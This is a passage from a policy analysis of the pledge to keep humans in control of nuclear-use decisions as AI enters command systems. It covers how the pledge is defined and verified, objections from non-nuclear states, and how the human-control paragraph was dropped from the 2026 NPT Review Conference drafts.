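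That shortage of time comes largely from missile flight times and plans for rapid launch, which a pledge about AI would not change. Gryazin therefore also recommends de-alerting, which lengthens the time a state needs to launch and so reduces the pressure to act on a warning. Kimball wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. These changes might help the president in the example more than any wording about keeping a human in the loop, but they would require far more of the nuclear-armed states.

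### Can anyone define or verify human control?

The scenario supports the first common criticism, that nobody has defined the pledge. In October 2025 Su and colleagues found that states had not yet specified which "critical" actions must remain under human control. In 2023 Saltini found that all of the P5 accepted the idea of a human in the loop, but that it was unclear how far their interpretations overlapped. The American, British and French positions were fairly explicit, China's was ambiguous and Russia's was vaguer still.

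Talks on conventional autonomous weapons have not settled what human control means either. Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement" in those talks, and the United Kingdom says that involvement will vary with the context. The Pentagon prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", partly because nobody can control a weapon continuously from launch to impact. It sets a stricter standard for nuclear weapons, but other states may not make the same distinction.

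Critics say the pledge offers little protection on its own. Su and colleagues quote an article by Saltini and a co-author that calls such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and governance back them. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) describes the human-in-the-loop principle as necessary but "woefully insufficient".

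The main defence of a vague pledge is that it gives states a place to start, and the details could follow one function at a time. In their March paper, Su and colleagues point out that nuclear-armed states find the principle acceptable because it lowers the risk of accidental use without requiring fundamental changes to their forces or strategies. This defence is fair if states eventually adopt the second tier. If they don't, the pledge will probably change very little, because its first signatories described it as existing policy.

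Verification is the harder problem because AI doesn't necessarily change anything about a weapon that an inspector or a satellite could see. Even an inspector who found the software would struggle to establish how much it had influenced a decision. Su and colleagues judge that the access needed to verify a nuclear commitment is "practically impossible", even between states that cooperate. Saltini agrees that there is no simple way to check. The physical gap Kimball proposes between warning and launch systems would be easier to inspect than software, but only if a state let inspectors in.

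SIPRI's researchers place their hopes in confidence-building measures, which could develop shared habits first and formal agreements later. A pledge could also have some domestic effect. US legislation from 2024 states that AI must not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, and Congress can question officials about this in a way that Beijing can't. But that does little to reassure a rival, and reassurance is a large part of the pledge's purpose.

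### Does the pledge legitimise nuclear use?

Some states without nuclear weapons object to the pledge to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, even if everyone keeps it. By agreeing to it, they may seem to accept that a human can properly make that decision.

This objection appears to have kept the pledge out of a major text on military AI. In February 2023 the United States released a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines open to any state. The draft repeated the 2022 sentence on human control, but the version that the United States opened for endorsement that November omitted it. Fifty-eight states had endorsed that version a year later.

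The United States said publicly that consultations with allies had shown a need for "much more discussion" of AI and nuclear weapons. Saltini, citing confidential sources in the US government, reports that Washington dropped the sentence to accommodate new endorsers, particularly from the Global South and among parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states expressed the same worry in closed meetings. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they come from both sides of the negotiation and fit the public explanation, so they are probably right.

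One reply to the objection is to add a disclaimer. The 2024 Seoul blueprint restored the sentence "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons" and still drew wide support. SIPRI's October report suggests that states revisit the sentence dropped in 2023. Not all of the Global South shares the objection, since the African Group asked for human control over nuclear weapons at the 2025 Preparatory Committee.

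A rule can also limit a practice without approving of it. Rules on the treatment of prisoners restrain armies without endorsing war. But the objectors are right that the 2022 text makes nuclear use sound like an ordinary right of states, because it refers to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". A commitment that machines will not initiate nuclear use would avoid this, because it would restrict machines without appearing to give presidents a right to use nuclear weapons.

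## Is the NPT the right place, and what happened there in 2026?

Supporters of a commitment to human control disagree about whether to seek it through the NPT. Both sides can cite the 2026 Review Conference, where the commitment appeared in three successive drafts with wide backing but was dropped a day before the end.

### The dispute over the forum

The main argument for using the NPT is accountability. The P5 can promise human control anywhere, but at NPT meetings they face 186 other members to whom they have a legal obligation on disarmament. Three of the five brought the human-control pledge into the treaty's documents in 2022. The 2010 conference asked all five to report on their steps towards disarmament, so each already has a place to explain how it handles AI. Alvira adds that the review process shapes norms. She argues that if members leave AI out to protect consensus, the treaty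 could fall behind the technology that is changing nuclear risks.

An obvious objection to using the NPT is that four nuclear-armed states are outside it. India's missile strike on Pakistan in May 2025 involved two of them, and no NPT text can bind either one. A single member can also keep any sentence out of an agreed document.

Rand (2024) argues that raising AI could even make existing disputes worse. She wrote *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, just after the 2024 Preparatory Committee, where calls for more talk about AI seemed almost unanimous. She worries that states would tie AI to their other quarrels. Russia has refused arms control talks with the United States on the grounds that it can't separate them from the war in Ukraine. A state could likewise refuse to discuss AI in its command system until its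 rivals cut the missiles that make it want faster decisions. Rand also thinks vague talk about AI transforming nuclear war could feed an arms race.

She would start with a separate group of experts, modelled on the one that governments set up to discuss autonomous weapons, and pass its findings to the NPT later. She acknowledges that the autonomous weapons group has not agreed on definitions either. Experts might take as long as diplomats to agree on what human control means, but they would probably understand better which systems they were discussing.

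In their October 2025 SIPRI report, Su and colleagues also preferred other forums for the near term. These were the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which produced the Seoul blueprint, and an informal dialogue called Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND). Both can include states outside the NPT, and neither needs 191 governments to accept a text. However, Pakistan supported the Seoul blueprint, while China and Russia, the two NPT members whose promises would have added most, did not.

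Alvira grants that Rand's worries have some merit, but she proposes staying inside the NPT and starting with a less sensitive subject. That subject is how AI can help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. By 2021 the agency had more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, and software could greatly reduce the time inspectors spend reviewing the footage. She also suggests forming an independent group of technical experts and says UNIDIR could host discussions of the group's research.

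Schiff and Ashtakala wanted France, the United Kingdom and the United States to promote civilian uses at the 2026 conference together with the Vienna Group of Ten, non-nuclear members that work on such issues. They proposed a technical dialogue on AI in verification and an "AI-Nuclear Safety Center" to train power-plant operators in developing countries.

Rand and Alvira mostly agree on the topic, since one of Rand's examples of a good first subject is AI that analyses satellite images for verification. They disagree about which forum should discuss it. The drawback of starting with verification is that better inspections do nothing about false alarms or rushed launch decisions, and agreement on inspections may never lead to agreement on those dangers. Alvira concedes that many non-nuclear members are wary of strengthening inspections while disarmament is stalled. Safeguards, the IAEA's inspection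 system, were also one of the most political subjects in 2026 because of Iran.

### Five drafts in sixteen days

Agreeing on wording had already proved hard at the 2025 Preparatory Committee. China objected to a draft recommendation on "meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems because, it said, the phrase was "poorly defined". Alvira reports that in the revised draft, the P5 would instead have reaffirmed human control over "decisions to use" the weapons. The committee adopted neither version.

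Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, president of the 2026 conference, circulated his "zero draft" on 6 May, midway through the second week. That was unusually early. In 2022 a comparable draft appeared only in the final week, according to Elbahtimy (2026) in *The Clock Ticks Down*.

The table shows the paragraph on human control in all five versions. The numbered versions are revisions of NPT/CONF.2026/CRP.2. The wording of Rev.1 comes from an unofficial side-by-side comparison, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*. The comparison's text of Rev.2 matches the passage that Elbahtimy (2026) quotes in *One Day To Go*, which makes the rest of the comparison more credible.

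| Draft | Date | Human control | Risks of new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | "Effective maintenance" of control over nuclear weapons at all times | Members to work towards measures on risks such as entanglement and interference with command systems |
| Rev.1 | 13 May | "Human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" | The same, now naming AI |
| Rev.2 | 17 May | "Full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and involvement over the same decisions | AI still named; entanglement and interference gone; benefits of new technology added |
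| Rev.3 | 21 May | Nothing | "Discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Rev.4 | 22 May | Nothing | The same phrase |

Many states supported the zero draft's wording on human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. Several wanted more text on AI in nuclear command systems and a firmer duty on the P5 to keep decisions about nuclear use under effective human control.

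They got part of this in Rev.1, which named AI and referred to decisions, but it also narrowed the pledge from the weapons themselves to "decisions to employ" them. Viet seems to have borrowed "control and involvement" from the 2022 American, British and French paper but left out that paper's reference to informing and executing the decision. Critics might have been able to base an argument on the word "full" in Rev.2, but nobody had defined it.

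Under both revisions, the conference would also have welcomed the statements nuclear-weapon states had already made about human control. Viet was presumably looking for wording that these states could accept as a description of their existing policy.

Rev.3, released on 21 May, the day before the conference ended, did not mention human control. Viet had cut the text from 93 operative paragraphs to 45, and the sentence on AI was one of many cuts. Rev.2 would have urged the P5 to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war", and in Rev.3 this became a request to "explore voluntary measures". Elbahtimy notes that the list of concrete steps also shrank. One of the steps removed was keeping forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert". That may matter more than the loss of the sentence on AI, because lower alert levels would give leaders more time.

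### Who objected?

Support for the human-control text was unusually broad. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement (a large bloc of mostly developing countries), Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those who endorsed some version of it. Cambodia argued that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia objected that the reference to human control was unnecessary.

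Accounts differ on how isolated Russia was. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, writes that Russia alone opposed the language on AI in command systems and insisted on hedging heavy enough to make the text meaningless. Sethi and Samudra name no other objector, but they blame the nuclear-armed states as a group, because they think these states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the P5 "worked together to methodically eliminate" more specific commitments from the draft. They were describing measures to reduce the number and role of nuclear weapons, and did not single out the AI paragraph.

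The open part of the last full negotiation does not settle the matter. A machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), shows delegates starting the afternoon of 18 May at paragraph 12 of Rev.2's preamble. By the next day some members had asked to close the meeting to observers, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026). Its account of the reading stops at paragraph 14 of the draft, well before the human-control text in paragraph 59.

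Russia was probably the only state to oppose the paragraph openly, since both accounts that name an objector name only Russia. It is less clear that the other four fought to keep it. China had its own complaint about similar wording in 2025. The bargaining-chip theory fits France, the United Kingdom and the United States less well, because they put forward a broader version of the pledge in 2022 and apparently asked for nothing in exchange.

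### What Russia and the United States had reported

Russia's objection looks odd beside the national report it submitted before the conference. In that report, Russia said it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by its top military and political leaders, and called this approach "an absolute constant" in the face of technological progress. According to the newsletter post *Messages from Moscow* (strategicsimplicity, 2026), this was the first such Russian statement its author knew of, and the author hoped it meant Russia might accept similar language in New York. The statement is firmer than what the head of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces had said earlier.

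In its later report, the United States also promised to keep a human in the loop. Both governments therefore already claimed to be doing roughly what Rev.2 called for, and the American promise was arguably wider because it also covered the information that reaches the president.

Perhaps Russia meant "unnecessary" literally. But a national report describes current policy in a government's own words, which it can change in the next report. A sentence in a consensus document would have been harder to drop, as the persistence of the 2000 and 2010 commitments shows. Russia also wrote in its report that it would not pursue risk reduction through the P5 group and that such measures depend on the wider security situation. Agreeing to a shared rule on human control would have fit poorly with those positions.

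The report still helps the case for the NPT. Russia had not endorsed the REAIM text or joined the Biden–Xi statement, but it did put something in writing in a document addressed to NPT members.

Those members lacked a way to ask about it. Rev.3 would have added a session at each Review Conference on each P5 state's report, with questions circulated in advance. A delegate could have asked what "decisive" involvement means if software raises the alarm. Rauf writes that the last draft moved these discussions from open to private meetings. On the final day the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea and Russia and China opposed it, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), so the section was not adopted either.

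### Why the conference failed

AI did not cause the conference to fail. Viet concluded that there was no consensus, so he never put Rev.4 forward for adoption. He mentioned difficulties with more than one section, but he called the language on Iran "a very important reason". The disputed line was that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and also objected that Viet had removed an earlier condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

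By then the human-control text had been gone for a day. Members had discussed AI for weeks without it becoming the main obstacle, which is weak evidence against Rand's fear that it would damage consensus. The evidence is weak because Viet removed the paragraph before anyone had to choose between it and an agreement. Supporters of the pledge gave it up for a compromise, which then collapsed over a different issue.

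### Other forums after New York

The UN General Assembly had already gone further in December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23, sponsored by Mexico, on human control of command systems that use AI. The Assembly decides by vote, so a single objector cannot block a resolution. According to *Messages from Moscow*, this one passed despite opposition from Russia and the other nuclear-weapon states.

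That opposition is awkward for France, the United Kingdom and the United States after their 2022 pledge. They may have disliked other parts of the resolution, or objected to non-nuclear states drafting rules for their command systems. The Assembly could adopt stronger wording than the NPT only without the support of the governments that would have to act on it.

The gap is wider still at the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has 99 parties by Rauf's count, none of them with nuclear weapons. Its members issued their own call on 4 December 2026, at the end of the treaty's first review conference. The call can add to the pressure for a norm, but it binds no state that runs a nuclear command system.

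Talks among the P5 would include the right governments, but no one else would be there to hold them to account. The Arms Control Association suggests that the five begin negotiating a binding declaration on effective human control, along with shared practices for limiting the risks of AI. On 21 May, the day the text on human control was dropped, France, the United Kingdom and the United States urged all five to hold talks on strategic stability and adopt "concrete risk reduction measures". In April, China's head of disarmament had dismissed an American proposal for such talks, saying that China had "no interest in them".

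Expert meetings can include a wider range of participants than any of these, but they have less authority. A SIPRI workshop in Stockholm on military AI and nuclear escalation drew participants from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, so at least two of those states were outside the NPT. Participants could compare fears about particular systems, much as SIPRI's researchers want governments to do, without committing any government to anything.

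The institutes that have assessed the conference were disappointed to varying degrees. *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), published in the Arms Control Association's magazine *Arms Control Today*, concludes that the conference "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons". Wan (2026), who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, is a little more hopeful in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*. He saw real interest in AI risk across a wide range of members and expects the discussion to continue, partly outside the treaty. He thinks even a successful outcome document would have left the main nuclear problems untouched. He also wants states to look beyond AI to cyber, space and long-range conventional weapons, which can also put nuclear forces at risk.

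The next preparatory meeting is in 2028 and the next Review Conference is in 2031, so any agreement on AI before 2028 will have to be reached outside the NPT's meetings.
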